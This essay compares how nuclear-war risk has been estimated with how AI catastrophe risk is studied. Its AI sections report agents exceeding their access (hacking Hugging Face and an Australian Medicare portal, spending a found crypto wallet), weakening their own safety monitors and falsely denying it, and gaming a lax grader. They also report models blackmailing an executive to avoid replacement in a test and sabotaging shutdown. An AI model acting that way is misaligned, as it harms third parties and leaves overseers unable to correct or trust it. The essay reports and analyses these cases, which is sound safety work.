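The smoke from burning cities might kill far more people than the fires. Scientists largely overlooked this until 1982, when Paul Crutzen and John Birks published calculations of how much smoke a nuclear war would produce. Nuclear winter, the global cooling that such smoke could cause, requires a chain of events.

Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and the fires produce black soot. The heat carries some of the soot upwards. Below about 10 km, rain washes most of it out within days or weeks. Soot that rises into the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. The soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which lifts it higher. The ground beneath gets less light and cools, rainfall changes, and harvests fail. How many people starve then depends on food stocks, trade and what governments do.

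The amount of soot in the stratosphere is the product of five numbers: the area that burns, the fuel on each square kilometre, the share of the fuel that burns, the soot from each tonne of burnt fuel, and the share of the soot that rises high enough. Errors multiply, as they do in SaferAI's cyberattack models, so an error of a factor of two in each number could become a factor of 32 in the result. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical error would be closer to a factor of five. But they are probably not independent, because a city with little to burn produces both less soot and a weaker fire, which lifts the soot less high.

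### TTAPS and nuclear autumn

Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the best-known study of nuclear winter, called TTAPS after their initials, in *Science* in December 1983. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures in continental interiors fell far below freezing for weeks, even in summer. An attack of only 100 megatons, all on cities, also caused severe cooling. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds to spread the smoke unevenly and no oceans to warm the land, and TTAPS warned that coasts would be milder.

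The public heard about nuclear winter before the paper appeared. Sagan, an astronomer famous for his television series *Cosmos*, described it on 30 October in Parade, the Sunday magazine that had campaigned for the hotline, and presented it at a conference in Washington the next day. He also argued that both sides should cut their arsenals below the level that could set off the cooling. His fame brought the finding a very large audience, but it also let opponents treat the science as part of a campaign. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb, called Sagan a "propagandizer", but argued mainly that the uncertainties were too great to know what would happen.

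In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research published results from a three-dimensional model that included winds and ocean heat. The average cooling was well under half that of TTAPS, closer to a "nuclear autumn" than a winter, and they thought it was extremely unlikely to end the human race. Famine remained a danger, because a cool summer can destroy a harvest without any frost. Many people remembered the work as a refutation of nuclear winter, although it mainly corrected the size of the effect. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, similarly concludes that the large studies of the period moderated the most extreme predictions but supported the general finding of catastrophic cooling.

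Officials fitted nuclear winter to policies they already had. In 1985 the US Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told Congress that it was uncertain but possible, and that it strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that warnings from Soviet and American scientists had strongly encouraged him to seek disarmament. This is direct testimony from a leader who could act on the warnings, but he gave it long afterwards and also had economic reasons to disarm.

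### The Kuwait oil fires

In early 1991, Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that smoke from burning oil fields could rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. The fires darkened the sky at noon and cooled the Gulf region by several degrees, but most of the smoke stayed in the lower atmosphere and harvests in South Asia did not fail. Sagan later acknowledged the mistake in print.

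His forecast was specific enough to check, and its failure damaged the credibility of nuclear winter for years. The failure is weaker evidence about nuclear war, because the wells were hundreds of separate fires scattered across a desert, whereas a burning city might form a single fire many kilometres wide with a much stronger updraft. Kuwait showed that a large amount of black smoke is not enough to produce the predicted climate effects, and that a forecast must also correctly predict how high the smoke will rise.

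Forest fires have since provided better evidence of what happens to smoke that gets high enough. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, cites satellite observations of the 2017 Canadian fires, whose smoke entered the stratosphere and kept rising. This supports the claim that sunlight can lift smoke, but it does not show how much smoke a burning city would send that high.

### Modern models and the dispute over soot

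Research revived in 2007, when Alan Robock, Toon and their colleagues applied modern climate models to a war between India and Pakistan. They assumed that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs hit cities and that 5 million tonnes of soot reached the upper atmosphere, and found an average global cooling of more than 1°C that lasted for years. They also found that a war between the United States and Russia could still cool the Earth as much as the last ice age had, despite the large cuts in both arsenals since the 1980s. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that food shortages could starve more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Those figures assume that international trade in food stops, which depends on what governments do and can't be tested with a climate model.

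In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos disputed an earlier step in the argument, the amount of soot that would reach the stratosphere. They simulated the fires as well as the climate, and found that a war between India and Pakistan would send up too little soot to cause serious cooling. Robock's group objected that the simulation had burned an American suburb, which has much less fuel than the centre of a South Asian city. In 2020 a team at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, found that the outcome depended heavily on the amount of fuel. Smoke from fires with plenty of fuel rose high and caused years of cooling, while smoke from fires with little fuel soon washed out. The disagreement is therefore largely about what is in cities and how it burns, which war planners had declined to study.

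Ross observes that researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories doubt it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in the result, because a country that would starve after its own successful attack could not credibly threaten to strike first. He also complains that the laboratories do not work with the civilian groups. The university researchers have commitments of their own, often to disarmament. Only measurements of fuel and smoke can show whose assumptions are more accurate.

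### The 2025 National Academies report

Congress asked for an independent review in 2021, and the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in 2025. The committee looked at secret work on smoke, then reviewed the public research on every step in the causal chain. It ran no models and gave no estimate of cooling or deaths. Its instructions also excluded radioactive fallout, the main cause of the deaths estimated in the dispute over the missile silos.

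The committee proposed four scenarios as common starting points for future studies. The total yields below come from adding up its lists of warheads.

| Scenario | Warheads | In or beside urban areas | Total yield | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large: United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 | about 815 megatons | About half of deployed strategic weapons, plus 500 for regional use |
| Moderate: United States and China | 400 | 180 | about 154 megatons | About half of China's weapons and a similar American reply |
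| Regional: India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 | 3 megatons | About half of both arsenals |
| Single detonation | 1 | 0 | 0.02 megatons | A demonstration of resolve |

A 1985 study by the National Research Council, the National Academies' research arm, considered wars of up to 8,500 megatons. The committee's largest scenario has about a tenth of that explosive power, mainly because the American and Russian arsenals have shrunk by about 90 percent. The committee also criticised studies that assumed a country would fire its whole arsenal, and thought it more likely to fire about half. But by the committee's own account, the major studies of 1975, 1985 and 2019 had already assumed half.

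The choice of targets may matter more than the number of warheads. The regional scenario puts only 20 of its 150 warheads in or beside urban areas, because the committee expected most attacks to aim at military targets. In the 2007 study, all 100 bombs hit cities and produced about 50,000 tonnes of soot each. At that rate, 20 city fires would produce 1 million tonnes instead of 5 million, regardless of how high the soot rises. The committee's assumption follows published military doctrine, but it resembles Kahn's assumption that an attacker would spare cities, which Peierls had disputed.

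The committee considered the climate models relatively robust. It had much less confidence in the links on either side of them:

- how many weapons countries would use, and on what;
- how much fuel modern cities contain, how it would burn once buildings had collapsed, and how much soot would escape the rain;
- how crops, wild plants and sea life would respond to sudden cooling, since most research has studied gradual warming;
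- how people, markets and governments would react.

It called it a paradox that policymakers most need answers where the uncertainty is greatest. The first and last steps in the chain of calculations depend on human decisions, so better physics can do little to reduce the uncertainty there.

Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee publicly advised concentrating less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. Its members said that only the larger exchanges were likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere to have global effects, and that the effects of smaller ones would depend on circumstances. This advice is good for making studies comparable, and it removes the suspicion that researchers picked a war to get a frightening answer. But it would be a poor reason to stop studying the extremes, because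 the committee gave no probabilities for its scenarios and a government worried about global famine needs to know about the worst cases even if they are unlikely. The committee's report itself allows for wars more than twice or less than half the size of its baselines.

Its main recommendation was a series of model comparison projects like the ones climate scientists have run for decades. Several teams give their models the same inputs, such as a fixed amount of soot at a fixed height, and compare the results. If the results differ, the cause must be how the models represent the atmosphere. The fire researchers would supply the lowest and highest plausible amounts of soot, the climate modellers would work from those, and the crop modellers would start from the resulting temperatures. Separating the stages keeps errors in one from hiding errors in the next. The comparisons would also help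 where the evidence now depends on one model, as it does for the response of the oceans. Agreement would not prove the models right, because they can all contain the same mistake, as the blast experts' formulas did.

A separate United Nations panel of independent scientists is studying the physical and social effects of nuclear war and should report in 2027. It is the first UN study of the subject since 1988. In November 2026, *The Effects of a Nuclear War*, from Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with arms control, still described the panel's assessment as work in progress. Governments without nuclear weapons may trust the panel's report more than an American one because the UN appointed the panel, although it will face the same uncertainty about fires.

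### Models for an AI catastrophe

A few steps in AI catastrophe scenarios have comparable models. Epidemiologists can calculate how an engineered disease might spread, and engineers can work out how many chips a power station could run. Researchers can use "scaling laws" to predict quite accurately how a language model's errors in predicting text will fall as developers add computing power and data, but not which dangerous abilities will appear. METR's time horizons are a measured trend that no tested theory explains. Nobody has a validated model of which goals training produces, whether a system would hide them, or whether its developers would notice in time. Some writers compare AI risk to nuclear winter, but the nuclear winter argument includes a well-tested climate model, and the argument for AI risk has no equivalent. An analyst who leaves steps out because nobody can calculate them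 repeats the planners' mistake about fire, and one who guesses at them should show how much the answer changes under different guesses.

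## Accidents, near misses and laboratory demonstrations

Physicists could calculate what a nuclear weapon would do to a city, but not how likely one was to go off by accident or be fired without orders, because neither had ever happened. Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, studied the problem in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), written with the psychiatrist Gerald Aronson and the statistician Albert Madansky.

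### From small failures to a nuclear explosion

The question had become more urgent because the "sealed-pit" weapons of the late 1950s had the fissile core built in. Crews had kept the core of earlier bombs in a separate capsule and inserted it only when they needed the bomb, so a crash without the capsule in place could not cause a nuclear explosion. In early 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, still dismissed the risk of an accidental detonation as negligible, according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

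There had never been an accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion, so Iklé and his co-authors examined failures that had already happened and could contribute to one. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons had crashed, crews had dropped bombs by mistake, and some servicemen had severe mental breakdowns every year. Each kind of failure could remove one of the obstacles to a nuclear explosion. The arsenal was growing and the Air Force wanted to keep armed bombers in the air, so there would be more chances for several failures to coincide. The lack of explosions so far was poor evidence that the next few years would be safe, because there had been fewer weapons in earlier years and they were of different kinds.

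Deliberate acts had to be considered separately from accidents, because someone who knows how a bomb's safety devices work can switch them all off. If a bomb has three devices and each fails independently in one accident out of a thousand, all three will fail in one accident out of a billion, but that figure doesn't cover deliberate acts. Iklé later recalled, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, that the military sometimes gave a single airman access to a weapon, so one man could have triggered an unauthorized detonation.

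He recommended putting locks on the weapons themselves and adding more sensors that would keep a weapon inert until it had gone through the physical conditions of a real attack, such as a long fall. Other proposals included requiring two people for any step that could arm a weapon and screening those people more carefully for mental illness. An official could adopt any of these measures without knowing the probability of a detonation.

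### The locks of 1962

President Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (6 June 1962) ordered locks for every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces. The locks, which became known as permissive action links, kept a weapon from working until someone entered the right code.

The order came less than four years after Iklé's study, and the device was close to what he had proposed. But other people had the same idea for other reasons. In late 1960 members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases and found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by a lone American sentry. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist on the tour, took the problem to Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons. Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until there was a plan for locks. The computer scientist Steven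 Bellovin (2004) lists control over allies as the original motivation for the locks. A document quoted by the National Security Archive also mentions "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One", the danger Iklé had studied.

Early in the Kennedy administration, a weapons expert named Stern described several small failures to Jerome Wiesner, then the White House science adviser, and Albert Wohlstetter. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, a battery in which half the missiles had nuclear warheads had accidentally launched a missile, which fortunately had a conventional warhead. Stern himself had found a stored weapon with a safety device in the armed position. Kennedy later chose among options that Wiesner had set out for him.

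Iklé's study probably helped make locks a respectable idea, but worry about allies seems to have mattered more in the decision to buy them. They were worth buying even if no airman would ever have fired a weapon on his own, because they cost little compared with the weapons and also solved a political problem. Nobody can show that a lock ever prevented an unauthorized explosion. Protection was also incomplete, since the 1962 order did not cover weapons outside NATO commands. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command set the missiles' launch codes to eight zeros so that they would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

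### A bomb in North Carolina

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One of the bombs went through most of the steps of a real attack. Its parachute opened, its timers ran, and it generated a firing signal when it hit the ground. It did not explode, because a cockpit switch had been left on "safe", which kept the corresponding switch inside the bomb from closing. Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety at Sandia, concluded in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, and that an electrical short during the break-up could plausibly have closed it.

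The additional environmental sensors that Iklé wanted could not have helped much at Goldsboro, because a bomb falling from a broken aircraft is exposed to nearly the same conditions as one dropped on purpose. Sandia's engineers later redesigned the weapons to address this kind of problem. They added "strong links", which block the firing circuit until they receive a signal too complicated for a stray current to reproduce, and "weak links", which fail early in a fire and disable the weapon.

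Officials also had to decide how much risk of an accidental nuclear explosion to accept. Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, describes an early standard that allowed a risk that would kill about as many Americans a year, on average, as natural disasters did. If disasters killed 500 people a year and an accidental explosion would kill 100,000, the standard would allow one explosion every 200 years. The Pentagon later adopted a much stricter standard, under which a weapon in an accident must have less than one chance in a million of a nuclear explosion. It has published accounts of 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, far too few to check whether weapons meet that standard. Engineers instead use tests, models and design features to support the claim that they do, as Weaver describes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*.

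### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet attack. Data from a training exercise had reached the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

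The next year's false alarms came from a faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 and 6 June 1980 the chip changed some of the zeros to twos, and screens elsewhere showed 2 missiles, then 220. Bomber crews started their engines. The figures changed erratically and differed between command posts, which helped officers recognise a fault.

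On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that an American attack would not begin with five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radar found nothing, and investigators later blamed sunlight reflected off high clouds. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might well have waited for the radar whatever he told them, so the common claim that he saved the world may be overstated.

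### Safeguards or luck

People have argued about what such incidents mean since the early 1960s, when *Accidental War*, by Goldstein and Miller, described two camps. One trusted the military's fail-safe techniques, and the other pointed to about 50 known weapon failures. Both could cite Goldsboro, where one safety device worked when several others no longer offered protection.

We can't tell from the absence of an accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion how likely one was, just as we can't tell from the years without a nuclear war how likely a war was. Bennett counts thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorized detonation in *Historical Case Study*. If each had carried a 10 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through all thirteen without one would have been about 25 percent. If each had carried a 1 percent chance, it would have been about 88 percent.

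Looking at what kept each incident from becoming a disaster, and whether it would work again, is more informative. In 1979 the officers checked the warning against sensors that did not share its fault, as the system was designed to let them do, which is good evidence for the safeguards. Petrov's case is more worrying because an officer with more faith in the satellites might have passed the warning on as real. Goldsboro falls somewhere between, because the switch was meant to prevent an explosion but was not designed to survive the aircraft breaking up.

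Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, used the American record to test two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). High reliability theory, developed largely by researchers who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, holds that organisations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if they put safety first, build in backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accidents theory after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. He thought that serious accidents were inevitable in systems that have parts interacting in unexpected ways and leave little time to intervene, and that adding backups can make such systems more dangerous.

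Both theories are compatible with long periods without a disaster, so Sagan examined points on which they disagree, such as whether backups helped and whether the military learned from failures. He had expected high reliability theory to do better. Nuclear forces were a favourable case for it, as few organisations had more reason to be careful, but he found more support for Perrow's theory.

During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, bad wiring turned that alarm into the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights. In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. Its mission was to watch the radar so that commanders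 could tell an attack on Thule from a communications failure. If one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have had convincing evidence of an attack that had not happened.

Sagan also found that officers often treated a near miss as proof that the system worked, and had career reasons to do so. His critics could fairly answer that he studied failures and not the many occasions when safeguards worked unnoticed. His evidence undermines the assurances officials gave at the time, which left out kinds of failure that later occurred, but it cannot be used to estimate the probability of accidental war. In a history released to the National Security Archive, an insider at a weapons laboratory accepted that the risk of an unintended detonation could never be zero or "really known".

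### The AI incidents of 2026

AI companies now have their own records of small failures. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, on their own initiative. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this the first known autonomous AI cyberattack. OpenAI then set up a public page listing unauthorized actions by its agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In one case, during a test, an agent made a payment with a cryptocurrency wallet it had come across. In its written reasoning, the agent considered whether it had permission and then decided that the money was effectively abandoned.

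The best-documented case is the breach of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it broke into another agency's portal and retrieved some. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and emailed the agency on 10 September. The agency's staff noticed the email a day and a half later. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister said much the same.

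In October OpenAI described two agents that had weakened its own safety monitoring. According to ABC News, both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One falsely told its user that it had not removed a monitor. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

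These cases are directly relevant to the early steps of *AI 2027*, in which training mostly rewards success and the AI comes to treat rules as obstacles. Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio's explanation that a scoring program that doesn't detect cheating rewards it, which makes cheating more likely. In a case involving another government website, OpenAI's automated grader did not consistently mark an agent down for getting around access controls. That fits Bengio's explanation but doesn't prove that training caused the behaviour.

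| Step in a loss-of-control scenario | Evidence from the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| Training rewards cheating that nobody notices | Plausible, with some support from the inconsistent grader |
| An agent breaks rules to finish a task | Clear, in several settings |
| An agent weakens the systems that watch it | Two cases, both apparently as a by-product of a task |
| An agent misleads people about what it did | At least one false denial, with an uncertain motive |
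| An agent pursues a hidden goal across many tasks | Not shown by the Medicare, wallet or monitoring cases |
| AI systems defeat a determined effort to stop them | Not shown by those cases either |

The table's lower rows matter most for a catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a website to complete a research task is still trying to do the task, which is far from planning against its developers. That difference offers only limited reassurance, like the safety features that comforted the Joint Chiefs in 1958, because neither the agents' restraint nor an alarm ended the Medicare breach. OpenAI learned of it weeks after the agent had finished, so detection failed, though the breach happened to do little harm.

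The cases also don't show how often such incidents happen. Nineteen is few compared with billions of runs, but OpenAI took months to find many of them and may have missed others. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents from various companies clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Its compilers were looking for such cases, so that proportion can't be applied to ordinary use.

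Sagan had to reconstruct what tired officers had been thinking, but investigators of AI incidents can read an agent's written reasoning if developers keep it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that they do, because it can help identify causes. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns, however, that future models may learn to leave things out of their written reasoning.

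OpenAI says it responded to the incidents by blocking models from the live internet during training and evaluation and by extending its monitoring. Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator in response to the breach, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Cutting off internet access during tests resembles Iklé's locks because it makes sense whether the agents are scheming or careless.

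### Blackmail at an invented company

Researchers can test AI models for misalignment directly, as others have tested them for escalation in war games. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers. In the best-known test, a model managed email for a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon.

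Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The researchers varied two pressures on the model: the threat of replacement and a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's new direction. Either pressure alone led some models to blackmail, and blackmail almost disappeared when both were removed. Telling the models not to behave this way reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it.

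Anthropic deliberately built a situation in which blackmail was nearly the only way for the model to protect its position, and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Like a result from a war game built around a desperate crisis, the 96 percent figure shows only that the model can behave this way. The comparison between conditions shows what triggers the behaviour. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in under 7 percent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This makes the test harder to interpret, because a model may behave better in a test it recognises than in real use.

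### Lessons from a chimp

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the same dangers, sharply criticized this research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared studies of AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers had believed that a chimpanzee called Nim was forming sentences in sign language. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied the videos, he concluded that Nim was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts.

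Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in the AI studies, including reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions and a weak theory of what scheming is. They also objected to words such as "wants" and "pretends", which assume the conclusion. They wanted researchers to state hypotheses in advance and compare behaviour with and without the supposed cause, but they did not say that the danger was imaginary.

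A dispute over shutdown tests shows the value of this advice. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow itself to be shut down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the model was confused about whether the shutdown or its task took priority. When they stated clearly that the shutdown did, the sabotage stopped. Palisade replied with further tests in which some models still interfered with shutdown after clearer instructions. Each round of tests narrowed the possible explanations, which has never happened in the arguments about Petrov.

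Defenders of the demonstrations have good answers to the wider criticism. A single well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that models never do something, and the blackmail study included controls. Defenders can also point to the incidents of 2026, since nobody had invented the Australian website to tempt an agent. But the critics' advice about language still applies to those incidents. A false denial may be a lie to avoid correction or a mistaken report of what the agent had done, and the two call for different remedies.

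### Beginners in a laboratory

In some AI catastrophe scenarios, a person uses an AI to make a biological weapon, and the AI need not be misaligned. Models outscore experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, which suggests that they could help a beginner. Hong and colleagues tested this with beginners in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

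Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use language models and the internet or the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the skills needed to produce a virus. The researchers registered their analysis plan before learning which group was which, and independent judges assessed the results. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

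This result is not evidence of a benefit, but with only nine successes the trial could have detected only a very large one. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

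The trial is strong evidence that AI models with high scores on written tests did not turn beginners into competent virologists in mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about late 2026, because the models have improved greatly and people have had more practice using them. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills the novices lacked. But anyone who doubts that the result still holds can repeat the experiment with a current model, an option RAND's analysts did not have.

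## Expert probabilities for events without precedent

Researchers can't rerun the Cold War to count how often it ends in nuclear war, so any estimate of the probability has to rely heavily on people's judgement. Experts have offered their judgements since the first years of the arms race, at first as warnings in words and later as percentages.

### Forecasts that the bombs would soon go off

In December 1960 C. P. Snow, an English novelist who had trained in science and spent twenty years as a government official, gave a speech to American scientists called *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He told them that they had to choose between a risk and a certainty. The risk was an agreement to limit nuclear weapons, beginning with a ban on tests. Without an agreement, he said it was certain that the arms race would speed up and other countries would join it. By his forecast, China and several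 other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and some of those bombs would go off within ten years at most.

People often quote Snow's ten-year forecast without its condition, which makes it look easier to judge than it is. The 1963 test ban treaty still allowed underground tests, so it may not have been the agreement Snow wanted. His forecast of disaster never applied if it was, and was wrong if it wasn't. China tested a bomb in 1964, but the several other nuclear states he forecast had not emerged by 1966, and by the end of 1970 no nuclear weapon had exploded in war or by accident.

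The word "certainty" was a mistake on either reading. Snow argued that if enough states made enough weapons, some would explode through accident, folly or madness, and he called this a statistical truth. That may be true in the very long run, but it doesn't establish when an explosion would happen. A 95 percent chance of at least one explosion within ten years would require a risk of about 26 percent every year, and he gave no evidence for a risk that high.

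Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made a more careful forecast in 2004. He wrote that on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the following decade was more likely than not. No such attack happened, but that counts only mildly against him, because an event with a probability slightly above 50 percent should fail to happen almost half the time. He could also say that governments had changed course.

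Percentages remove some of this vagueness. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger et al., 2024) collects several earlier surveys that asked for them.

| Year and respondents | Event | Median probability | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 nuclear experts | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | None so far |
| 1997, 23 non-experts | The same | 30% | None so far |
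| 2005, 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | None by 2015 |
| 2022, 12 experts on nuclear and similar risks | Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2030 | 1% | None so far |

Only the 2005 forecast has run its full term. The attack didn't happen, but an event with a 20 percent chance should fail to happen four times out of five. Measuring calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, requires many forecasts with known results, and there are almost none for nuclear war.

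### The Delphi method

RAND tried to get better estimates by combining those of several experts. In its first such experiment, in 1951, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven people to take the viewpoint of a Soviet planner choosing industrial targets in the United States. According to FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*, they had to estimate how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by three quarters.

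The panel had four economists, a specialist in how buildings withstand bombing, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) states that the aim was to get the most reliable consensus the group could give. Each expert answered a series of detailed questionnaires and, between rounds, received selected information from the others. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) later listed the method's defining features: the experts' answers are anonymous, the organisers give the group a summary before each new round, and a statistic such as the median serves as the group's answer. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to dominate.

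The gap between the highest and lowest estimates narrowed from a hundredfold to a little over twofold. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and the final ones from 167 to 360, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*.

The experts' agreement does not show that their estimates were accurate, and no attack ever took place against which to check them. People may move towards the group because they have learned something, or because they don't want to be the odd one out. If the expert who said 5,000 had been right, the process would have moved him away from the correct answer. The experts also worked from the same figures on production and the location of targets, so more rounds would not have removed an error in those figures.

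Dalkey had better evidence from questions whose answers he could look up, on which groups usually became more accurate from one round to the next. This supports using Delphi where people know pieces of the answer and can pool them. It provides much weaker support for using Delphi on questions about a nuclear war, because the whole panel may know very little about the subject.

A few years later, RAND published a harsh review of the Delphi method, which it had invented. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and thought it was useful only as an informal way to stimulate ideas. One of his objections was that experts and laypeople often gave indistinguishable results. The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war fit this objection, since experts gave 29 percent and other people gave 30 percent, but the groups were tiny.

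### What 81 quiet years can show

Another way to estimate the risk, besides asking experts, is to use the historical record. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years between August 1945 and August 2026. If the yearly risk *p* was constant and each year was independent of the others, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use is (1 − *p*) to the power of 81.

That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3.6 percent. In statistical terms, the record excludes higher yearly risks at the 95 percent level, meaning that any higher risk would have produced so long a peace less than one time in twenty. The record doesn't exclude any lower risk, so 3.6 percent is an upper bound rather than an estimate.

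To estimate a probability, people often use a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has happened *k* times in *n* trials, the rule puts its chance on the next trial at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If each year counts as a trial, 81 years without the use of nuclear weapons in war gives a chance of 1/83, or about 1.2 percent, for the next year.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of nuclear use in the next 20 years |
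|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 10% |
| 1.2% (Laplace's rule) | 37% | 21.5% |
| 3.6% (the ceiling) | 5% | 52% |

The record in the table is therefore consistent with future nuclear use being very unlikely, and also with it being about as likely as not.

Laplace's rule is less objective than it looks. It assumes that, before any evidence, a yearly risk of 90 percent is as plausible as one of 1 percent. Another standard starting assumption, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives about 0.6 percent a year, half as much. The rule should also be reapplied after each year without nuclear use, which lowers the estimate for the next 20 years from 21.5 percent to just under 20. Starting the count after Nagasaki matters more. If 1945 is included as a year in which a country used nuclear weapons, the yearly estimate doubles to 2.4 percent. There is a fair reason to leave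 it out, since only one country had the bomb then and it had no retaliation to fear, but that is a judgement about history and doesn't follow from the formula.

The assumption of a constant risk is the least believable. Theodore Sorensen, one of Kennedy's closest advisers, reported that the president had put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Suppose that 1962 carried a one-in-three risk and every other year only 0.2 percent. The chance of having had no nuclear war would be about 57 percent, so the record also fits these assumptions fairly well. The risk over the next 20 years would then be about 4 percent if there were no comparable crisis, and far higher if there were one. We would need to know how often such crises occur, and we can't learn that by counting years without a nuclear war.

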